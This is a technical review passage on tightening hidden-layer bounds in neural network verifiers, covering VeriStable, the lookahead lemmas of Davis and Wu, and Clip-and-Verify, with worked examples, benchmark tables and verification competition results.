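*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) extends NeuralSAT with a step that tries to make more neurons stable. The extended verifier, VeriStable, selects up to 64 undecided neurons, preferring those with a bound close to 0. It tightens each neuron's bounds with an integer program, as β-CROWN does at the root of the search on very small networks. Phases that are already fixed become constants in the program, so it gets smaller as the search goes deeper.

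VeriStable starts with the bound closer to 0. If tightening it makes the neuron stable, the other bound no longer matters and VeriStable skips it. If the solver fails to finish, the search continues with the bounds it has.

VeriStable also adds restarts and a parallel search that can process thousands of subproblems at once. The ablation uses 51 hard problems on digit classifiers, with a limit of 900 seconds each.

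| Added to NeuralSAT | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 867 s |
| Stabilisation | 6 | 833 s |
| Parallel search | 14 | 713 s |
| Parallel search and restarts | 17 | 741 s |
| Parallel search and stabilisation | 38 | 431 s |
| All three | 48 | 330 s |

Stabilisation added only two solved problems on its own, but 24 with parallel search and 31 with parallel search and restarts. One likely reason is that each stable neuron narrows the tree, so a parallel search can cover a larger share of it at once. VeriStable stabilised more neurons early in the search than later, and deducing a phase early removes the most subproblems.

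This is strong evidence for tightening during the search, because the hardware and the branching rule stayed the same. However, it measures the gain from adding integer programs to NeuralSAT's usual bounds, not the gain from recomputing those bounds. The machine had a 64-core processor for the integer programs as well as a GPU, so the gain might be smaller with fewer cores.

### Comparisons with GPU verifiers

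Duong and colleagues ran VeriStable and α,β-CROWN, which both use a GPU, on the same machine. On the 51 hard problems, VeriStable solved 48, α,β-CROWN 40 and MN-BaB 20. But this benchmark favours VeriStable, because the benchmark's creators had removed every problem that α,β-CROWN or MN-BaB could solve within 200 seconds. On the four standard benchmarks in the same study, VeriStable and α,β-CROWN each proved 392 properties, and the original NeuralSAT proved 367. Deduction made NeuralSAT competitive with α,β-CROWN, which normally inherits its bounds, but gave no clear advantage on these benchmarks.

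Comparing Marabou with GPU verifiers is less informative because the hardware differs, so Isac and colleagues also ran NeuralSAT on CPUs. It proved 135 ACAS Xu properties, compared with 95 for PICID and 110 for PICID with 16 cores, so its lead there cannot come from a GPU. NeuralSAT's stronger bounding methods are a plausible reason, although it can also split the input box on networks this small.

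NeuralSAT still combines learned conflicts with bounds computed on a GPU. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), NeuralSAT entered every benchmark in the regular track without benchmark-specific tuning.

### Storing deductions for later subproblems

In *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, Davis and Wu (2026) offer an alternative to recomputing bounds in every child. Before the search starts, they fix each unstable neuron first as active and then as inactive, tighten the bounds, and record which other neurons' phases follow. With k unstable neurons, this takes 2k bounding runs.

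In the worked network with c = ReLU(a) − ReLU(b), this test would show that c's neuron is inactive whenever a's is. Every later child with a ≤ 0 could then fix c's neuron as inactive without recomputing c's bounds. It also follows that a must be positive wherever c is positive. Ordinary back-substitution would miss this because a comes before c in the network.

A test at the root misses implications that hold only after several decisions. Repeating it in every subproblem would take too long, so Davis and Wu repeat it only when the search has returned to the root and has permanently fixed more ReLU phases since the last test.

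They added the method to both Marabou and α,β-CROWN, which already learned conflicts. Each verifier ran on the same hardware with and without it. The times are averages over proved properties.

| Verifier | Benchmark | Proved without | Proved with | Time without | Time with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou | ACAS Xu | 99 | 124 | 142.2 s | 75.6 s |
| Marabou | MNIST | 102 | 137 | 12.8 s | 37.7 s |
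| Marabou | SafeNLP | 242 | 266 | 42.5 s | 25.9 s |
| α,β-CROWN | CIFAR CNN-A-Adv | 91 | 92 | 5.1 s | 4.3 s |
| α,β-CROWN | CIFAR CNN-A-Mix | 88 | 90 | 13.3 s | 10.1 s |
| α,β-CROWN | CIFAR CNN-B-Adv | 95 | 97 | 17.9 s | 16.1 s |
| α,β-CROWN | TinyImageNet | 131 | 135 | 31.0 s | 30.0 s |

Marabou's average time rose on MNIST, probably because the average now includes harder properties that Marabou could not prove before. The method also tightens the root bounds and shortens learned conflicts, so the gains do not come from stored implications alone.

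Marabou gained 24 to 35 proved properties per benchmark, while α,β-CROWN gained one to four. The benchmarks differ, but the results for CNN-B-Adv suggest why a GPU verifier might benefit less. The average number of subproblems fell from 9,096 to 2,652. At the original average of 2 milliseconds per subproblem, this reduction should have saved almost 13 seconds, but the average time fell by less than 2 seconds. The tests before and during the search took about 4 seconds per property. Much of the rest of the difference may come from fixed start-up work and from smaller batches, which use the GPU less efficiently.

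## Clip-and-Verify: tightening hidden-layer bounds from stored linear limits

Davis and Wu work out at the root which ReLU phases follow from others and store the results for later subproblems. Clip-and-Verify, by Zhou and colleagues, instead stores linear limits on the hidden neurons, also computed at the root. In each child, it re-evaluates these limits on the inputs that the split constraints still allow. This tightens hidden-layer bounds without a new backward pass and takes a small fraction of the computation needed to recompute them fully.

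### What the root pass leaves behind

Back-substitution bounds a hidden neuron's value z between two linear functions of the input x, which hold everywhere in the input box. Verifiers usually compute l and u from these functions and then discard the functions. Clip-and-Verify keeps both functions for every unstable neuron. Because they hold on the whole input box, they also hold in every child subproblem.

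The stored functions also turn splits into constraints on the input. In a child with z ≤ 0, the stored lower limit on z must be at most 0 as well. In a child with z ≥ 0, the stored upper limit must be at least 0. Both conditions have the form

g·x + h ≤ 0.

For a neuron in the first hidden layer, this inequality is the exact split constraint. For a deeper neuron, some inputs outside the child also satisfy it, because the stored limits include the relaxations of the earlier layers. A child 12 splits below the root has 12 such inequalities. The verifier can use all of them to bound any neuron, whichever layers the splits are in, whereas β-CROWN's backward pass can use only the constraints in layers before the neuron it bounds.

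Re-evaluating a stored limit takes one multiplication per input. In the earlier example with five hidden layers of 100 neurons, and assuming 100 inputs, re-evaluating all 1,000 hidden-layer bounds takes 100,000 multiplications. This is twice the work of computing one output bound, while full recomputation takes 400 times the work of one output bound. The number of levels that tightening must save in a full tree to offset its own work therefore falls from 8.6 to 1.6.

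The stored limits need little memory, since all subproblems share them. The OVAL network Base has 3,072 inputs and 3,172 ReLUs, so two limits per neuron take at most 19.5 million coefficients, or 78 megabytes at four bytes each.

### Complete clipping

Clip-and-Verify uses the constraints in two ways. The first, complete clipping, tightens one neuron's bound at a time. If the stored lower limit on a neuron is v·x + k and the only constraint is g·x + h ≤ 0, the new lower bound is the minimum of v·x + k over the inputs in the box that satisfy the constraint.

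This is a linear program, but a very simple one. As in β-CROWN, the verifier adds the constraint to the objective with a multiplier β ≥ 0 and minimises over the whole box. For a box with centre x₀ and half-widths εᵢ, the result is

D(β) = (v + βg)·x₀ − Σ|vᵢ + βgᵢ|εᵢ + k + βh.

If any input satisfies the constraint, the maximum of D equals the minimum of the linear program. D is concave and piecewise linear. Its slope can change only at a breakpoint β = −vᵢ/gᵢ, where the coefficient of input i passes through 0 and the minimising value of that input jumps from one end of its range to the other. The verifier therefore sorts the breakpoints and checks them in increasing order until the slope is no longer positive. With n inputs, this takes on the order of n log n operations, without gradient steps or a solver.

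The earlier pair p = x₁ − 7x₂ + 6 and q = 5x₁ − x₂ − 7 shows the procedure for an upper bound, where the signs are reversed. The verifier wants the largest value of q in the child with p ≤ 0. The breakpoints are 1/7 and 5. At β = 0 the bound is the root value, 5. It falls at a rate of 22 up to β = 1/7, then at a rate of 1 up to β = 5, and rises after that. The lowest value is −3, so q's neuron is inactive. (The paper gives the first rate as 24, but its own formula yields 22.)

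Zhou and colleagues point out that this is the continuous knapsack problem, which a greedy method solves exactly. Over the whole box, q is largest at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = −2, where p is 22 and has to fall to 0 to satisfy the constraint. Raising x₂ lowers q by 1/7 for every unit that p falls, while lowering x₁ lowers q by 5, so the greedy method moves x₂ first. Moving x₂ all the way to 1 brings p down to 1 and q to 2. Lowering x₁ from 2 to 1 then brings p to 0 and q to −3. The two rates, 1/7 and 5, are the breakpoints.

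With several constraints, each has its own multiplier. The verifier uses coordinate ascent, optimising one multiplier exactly while holding the others fixed, then moving on to the next. The bound never gets worse, but a single pass may not reach the best value. For example, let x₁ and x₂ range from −1 to 1, and minimise −x₁ − x₂ subject to 2x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 and 2x₂ − x₁ ≤ 0. Adding the constraints gives x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, so the true minimum is 0. Without the constraints, the bound is −2. One pass raises it to −0.75, and a second pass raises it to about −0.19.

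The order of the constraints can also affect how tight the bounds are. Zhou and colleagues start with the constraints whose boundaries lie closest to the centre of the box. On one aircraft-network property, this ordering further tightened about 4% of 471 million bounds. The typical improvement in these bounds was only 0.03%, although a few improved by a large factor.

### Relaxed clipping

Relaxed clipping shrinks the input box and then re-evaluates all the stored limits on the smaller box. For a constraint g·x + h ≤ 0 and an input with gᵢ > 0, the verifier sets every other input to the end of its range that makes the constraint easiest to satisfy. The constraint then gives an upper limit on xᵢ:

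xᵢ ≤ (−h − Σ(gⱼx₀ⱼ − |gⱼ|εⱼ))/gᵢ,

where the sum covers the other inputs. If gᵢ is negative, the same expression is a lower limit. For a single constraint, the result is the smallest box that contains all the remaining inputs.

In the child with p ≤ 0, the box shrinks to x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≥ 5/7, which gives an upper bound on q of about −2.7, the same as in Marabou. Complete clipping lowers the bound to −3 because it excludes the corner of the new box where p is still positive.

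The verifier can process several constraints in parallel, each on the original box, or in sequence, each on the box left by the previous one. Parallel processing suits a GPU but can miss contradictions. Suppose a subproblem has the constraints p ≤ 0 and q ≥ 0, and no input satisfies both. On the original box, p ≤ 0 gives x₁ ≤ 1 and q ≥ 0 gives x₁ ≥ 1, so x₁ = 1 remains possible and the verifier keeps the subproblem. In sequence, the verifier first uses p ≤ 0 to get x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≥ 5/7. With that bound on x₂, q ≥ 0 requires x₁ to be at least 1.54, which contradicts x₁ ≤ 1, so the verifier prunes the subproblem. β-CROWN did not detect this contradiction in 20 gradient steps.

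Relaxed clipping works best with few inputs. It tightens a limit on an input only if the constraint excludes a whole face of the box. If all n inputs have the same half-width and coefficients of equal size, the box shrinks only when satisfying the constraint takes more than (n − 2)/n of the total change that the inputs can make from the centre. With two inputs, any required change is enough. With the 3,072 inputs of a small colour photograph, the threshold is 99.93%, so the constraint must rule out all but a tiny corner of the box. Real coefficients are unequal, so some input ranges may shrink sooner, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the method can become less effective in high dimensions. They rely on complete clipping for image networks.

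### The limits of stored limits

In the worked network, the child with a ≤ 0 has the constraint x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. Each input can still take any value from −1 to 1 with a suitable value of the other, so relaxed clipping leaves the box unchanged.

Complete clipping does better. With slope 0 for b, the root pass stores the limit c ≤ 0.5a + 1. On the whole box this reaches 2, but with a ≤ 0 it can't exceed 1. The range of c narrows from [−2, 2] to [−2, 1], and the upper side of its triangle changes from (c + 2)/2 to (c + 2)/3. Since ReLU(a) is 0 and c = −ReLU(b) in this child, the output satisfies

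f ≥ ReLU(b)/3 − 1/6.

The output bound rises from −0.5 to −1/6, but the verifier still has to split. Full recomputation gives c ≤ 0 and an output bound of 0.5, so the verifier prunes the child.

The difference arises because the stored limits account for the inputs a split excludes but not for the phase it fixes. The root's upper limit on ReLU(a) is 0.5a + 1, which equals 1 at a = 0, where ReLU(a) is 0. Recomputation would replace this term with 0. BaBSR's refresh has the opposite weakness, since it uses the new phase but lets x range over the whole box. A verifier could combine the two by adding interval propagation, which finds c ≤ 0 here with little extra work.

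The gain also depends on which limit the root pass stored. The root's upper bound on c is 2 for any slope α from 0 to 0.5 for b, so optimising that bound does not favour any slope in this range. In the child with a ≤ 0, however, the limit stored with slope α gives c ≤ 1 + 2α. With slope 0.5, the clipped bound is 2, the same as the root's.

Other slopes work better for other uses. Slope 1 gave the constraint that lowered b's upper bound to 4/3 after a split on c, whereas slope 0 gives no useful constraint on b. A single stored limit per side therefore can't be best in every child, but recomputing the bounds allows new slopes each time.

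Looseness from earlier layers also remains. If clipping narrows the range of a neuron in the second layer, the output's backward pass uses the smaller triangle, but the stored limits for the third layer still use the old one. In a deep network, the bounds on later layers therefore lack much of the improvement that full recomputation would give them.

Clipping can never loosen a bound, because it evaluates the same function on fewer inputs. Recomputation can widen a range if it ignores the split constraint, as it did for c in the child with a ≥ 0.

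### Which neurons to clip

Clipping every unstable neuron with every constraint can take too long, especially deep in the tree, where each child has many constraints. Zhou and colleagues therefore apply complete clipping only to the neurons with the highest BaBSR scores in each layer.

They tested different numbers of neurons on CNN-A-Mix, a small convolutional classifier of colour photographs. With no neurons clipped, the method is ordinary β-CROWN.

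| Neurons clipped | Properties proved | Average subproblems | Average time | Time per subproblem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 6,109 | 4.20 s | 0.7 ms |
| 20 | 86 | 4,462 | 4.24 s | 1.0 ms |
| 50 | 86 | 4,373 | 4.83 s | 1.1 ms |
| All | 85 | 1,882 | 8.23 s | 4.4 ms |

Clipping all neurons cut the number of subproblems by a factor of 3.2, but each one took 6.4 times as long. With 20 neurons clipped, total time barely changed, and the verifier proved two more properties. The averages include only proved properties, so the extra ones, which are probably hard, raise the averages for clipping.

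Two larger benchmarks show the same pattern. On cifar100, clipping the top 20 neurons per layer took 24.3 seconds on average and 640 subproblems, compared with 36.5 seconds and 521 subproblems for clipping all neurons. On tinyimagenet, the times were 15.1 and 22.7 seconds. Choosing the 20 neurons at random was slower than using the top 20, taking 29.1 seconds on cifar100 and 18.1 on tinyimagenet.

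Clipping every neuron can be worthwhile in a small network. On lsnc, a control benchmark whose network has 275 parameters and six inputs, total time fell steadily as the share of clipped neurons rose, from 13.4 seconds with none clipped to 7.7 seconds with all of them clipped. However, that test split the input box rather than ReLUs.

### Measured running times

In the earlier example from Zhou and colleagues, using stored limits takes 0.3 seconds per subproblem instead of 10. The network has hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, and 800 to 1,600 of these hidden neurons are unstable.

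The ratio of about 33 is more informative than the times. The OVAL network Wide has the same layer sizes, and refreshing its bounds with CROWN added only about 10 milliseconds per subproblem in BaDNB, which processes subproblems in large batches. The 10 seconds may be for a subproblem processed alone, or may include several rounds of slope optimisation. At 0.3 seconds per subproblem, even using the stored limits would be far too slow for β-CROWN, which processed more than 1,000 branches per second on Wide.

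Another experiment compares complete clipping with Gurobi on a property of the aircraft network ACAS Xu, again with input splitting. Clipping took 0.0028 seconds per round, while Gurobi took 2.47 seconds with a limit of 10 simplex iterations. The average errors were similar, at 0.00085 for clipping and 0.0007 for Gurobi. Gurobi needed only 2.50 seconds to solve the problems completely, which suggests that it spent most of its time on preparation.

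The factor of 880 probably reflects parallel hardware as well as the simpler algorithm. The test made 30 million calls, which would take more than two years at 2.47 seconds each, so each reported time must cover a batch of many small linear programs. A GPU can clip a whole batch at once. Google's solver PDLP can also run on a GPU, but with a limit of 10 iterations it failed to return a valid bound in 48% of calls.

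### Results with ReLU splits

The main experiments compare β-CROWN with and without complete clipping on the same hardware. The four benchmarks below come from the annual verification competition and use ReLU splits. The averages cover the properties that each version proved.

| Benchmark | Provable at most | Proved: β-CROWN | Proved: with clipping | Subproblems: β-CROWN | Subproblems: with clipping | Time: β-CROWN | Time: with clipping |
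|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cifar100 | 168 | 119 | 126 | 1,536 | 153 | 8.15 s | 6.59 s |
| tinyimagenet | 157 | 135 | 140 | 831 | 188 | 8.65 s | 9.48 s |
| cifar10-resnet | 72 | 60 | 63 | 2,106 | 478 | 9.17 s | 6.06 s |
| oval22 | 29 | 20 | 22 | 30,950 | 20,191 | 29.39 s | 28.15 s |

(Another table in the paper gives a verified share for cifar10-resnet that corresponds to 62 properties instead of 63.)

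Clipping proved more properties on every benchmark. It reduced the average number of subproblems by a factor of 10 on cifar100, about 4.4 on tinyimagenet and cifar10-resnet, and 1.5 on oval22. The average time changed much less, and it rose on tinyimagenet. Some of that time is fixed start-up work at the root, which clipping can't reduce, and the newly proved properties are probably harder than the rest.

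The comparison is cleaner on three smaller networks, where both versions verified the same share of images, so the averages probably cover the same images.

| Network | Images verified by both | Subproblems: β-CROWN | Subproblems: with clipping | Time: β-CROWN | Time: with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-A-Adv | 45.5% | 12,621 | 1,037 | 5.26 s | 1.35 s |
| CNN-A-Adv-4 | 46.5% | 2,066 | 299 | 1.25 s | 0.62 s |
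| CNN-A-Mix-4 | 51.0% | 482 | 150 | 1.05 s | 0.84 s |

Each subproblem took about three times as long with clipping, but there were 3 to 12 times fewer of them, so the total time fell on all three networks. BaDNB's refresh slowed each subproblem by a similar factor but never reduced their number enough to compensate. The two methods were tested on different networks, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Clipping probably did better because it enforces the split constraints.

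Clipping also works alongside the cutting planes that GCP-CROWN uses, which are extra constraints on several neurons. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* introduced BICCOS, which derives such constraints from combinations of phases that the search has ruled out.

| Benchmark | β-CROWN with clipping | BICCOS | BICCOS with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
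| cifar100 | 126 | 121 | 131 |
| tinyimagenet | 140 | 138 | 144 |
| cifar10-resnet | 63 | 63 | 64 |
| oval22 | 22 | 25 | 27 |

Tighter hidden-layer bounds helped more than cutting planes on the two largest benchmarks, but cutting planes helped more on oval22. Combining the two worked best in every case. Adding clipping to GCP-CROWN also raised the share of verified properties on oval22 from 83% to 90%.

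On the smaller image networks, clipping added at most one percentage point once BICCOS was in use. But on CNN-B-Adv, one of these networks, it still reduced the average number of subproblems from 5,758 to 2,678 and the average time from 10.8 to 7.7 seconds.

### The 96% reduction and input splitting

Zhou and colleagues report that clipping reduces the number of subproblems by up to 96%. The 96% reduction is on lsnc, where the verifier splits the input box and complete clipping cut the total from 142 million to 5.3 million. With ReLU splits, the largest reduction in the tables above is 92%, on CNN-A-Adv.

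Input splitting uses a different kind of constraint, which comes from bounding the output. This step gives the verifier a linear function that never exceeds f. The property holds wherever this function is positive, even if the function's minimum over the whole box is negative. So the verifier only needs to check the remaining inputs, where the function is 0 or less, and it uses this linear constraint to clip both child boxes.

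Clipping greatly reduced the time needed to prove that a neural controller keeps a physical system stable. Zhou and colleagues report that verifying a cart-pole controller took 1,602 seconds without clipping, 484 seconds with relaxed clipping and 142 seconds with complete clipping. For a simulated quadrotor, verification without clipping did not finish in three days, while relaxed clipping took 58 hours and complete clipping took 22. On a larger region of starting states, only complete clipping finished, in 29 hours.

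These networks have few inputs, which suits both forms of clipping, and the verifier recomputes its bounds on each smaller box anyway. The results support tightening hidden-layer bounds in hard problems, but they don't measure what a child subproblem gains over inheriting its parent's bounds after a ReLU split. Complete clipping also isn't always worthwhile with input splitting, as the earlier nn4sys result showed.

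### Current practice in α,β-CROWN

Clip-and-Verify is now part of α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 verification competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the α,β-CROWN team's description of its entry, in which the team presents the method as new that year and says it tightens hidden-layer bounds for both input and ReLU splits.

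It won again in 2026, ahead of 12 other tools. The team's description in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* still lists β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS but no longer mentions Clip-and-Verify. In 2025 the method appeared in a paragraph about that year's additions. The team may have removed that paragraph but kept using the method, so it is unclear from the description whether the 2026 entry used it.

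According to both descriptions, the verifier also optimises hidden-layer bounds jointly with the output bound. As with β-CROWN's algorithm, it may not do so in every child, and auto_LiRPA keeps the hidden-layer bounds fixed by default.

The competition's scoring has become more favourable to clipping. Kaulen and colleagues explain that since 2025 a tool has scored the same for any correct answer within the time limit, with no bonus for speed. Clipping's extra work on easy properties therefore no longer loses points, and a tool gains points if clipping helps it prove a few more hard ones. But we can't tell from the ranking how much clipping contributed, because each entry combines many techniques.

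### How much of the gap remains

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the field lacked an efficient way to tighten hidden-layer bounds and that their framework fills this gap. Their results support part of this claim, since clipping selected neurons reduced both the number of subproblems and the total time on several image networks.

Clipping still leaves many properties unproved. Of the potentially provable properties that β-CROWN left open, clipping proved 7 of 49 on cifar100, 5 of 22 on tinyimagenet, 3 of 12 on cifar10-resnet and 2 of 9 on oval22. Even with BICCOS, 37 remained open on cifar100. Looser hidden-layer bounds may be only one reason for this.

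The experiments also never compare clipping with full recomputation in the children of the same search, so we don't know how many more subproblems full recomputation would save. The worked network shows that the difference can decide whether a child needs another split. Clipping every neuron doesn't tell us how much full recomputation would save, because it still uses the limits from the root, and it was already too slow on the image benchmarks.

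Memory can also limit complete clipping, which needs space proportional to the number of subproblems in a batch times the number of neurons in the largest layer times the number of constraints. Zhou and colleagues name wide layers with many unstable neurons as a limitation and select critical neurons to keep the computation manageable.

Faster back-substitution could also narrow the gap. In *Dynamic Back-Substitution in Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, Kouvaros, Brückner and colleagues (2025) check which ReLUs are stable at every step of the backward pass and use this to simplify the coefficient matrix. They report significantly shorter bounding times with no loss of precision. Unlike stored limits, a faster backward pass would still account for the phases fixed by splits and use newly chosen slopes in each child.
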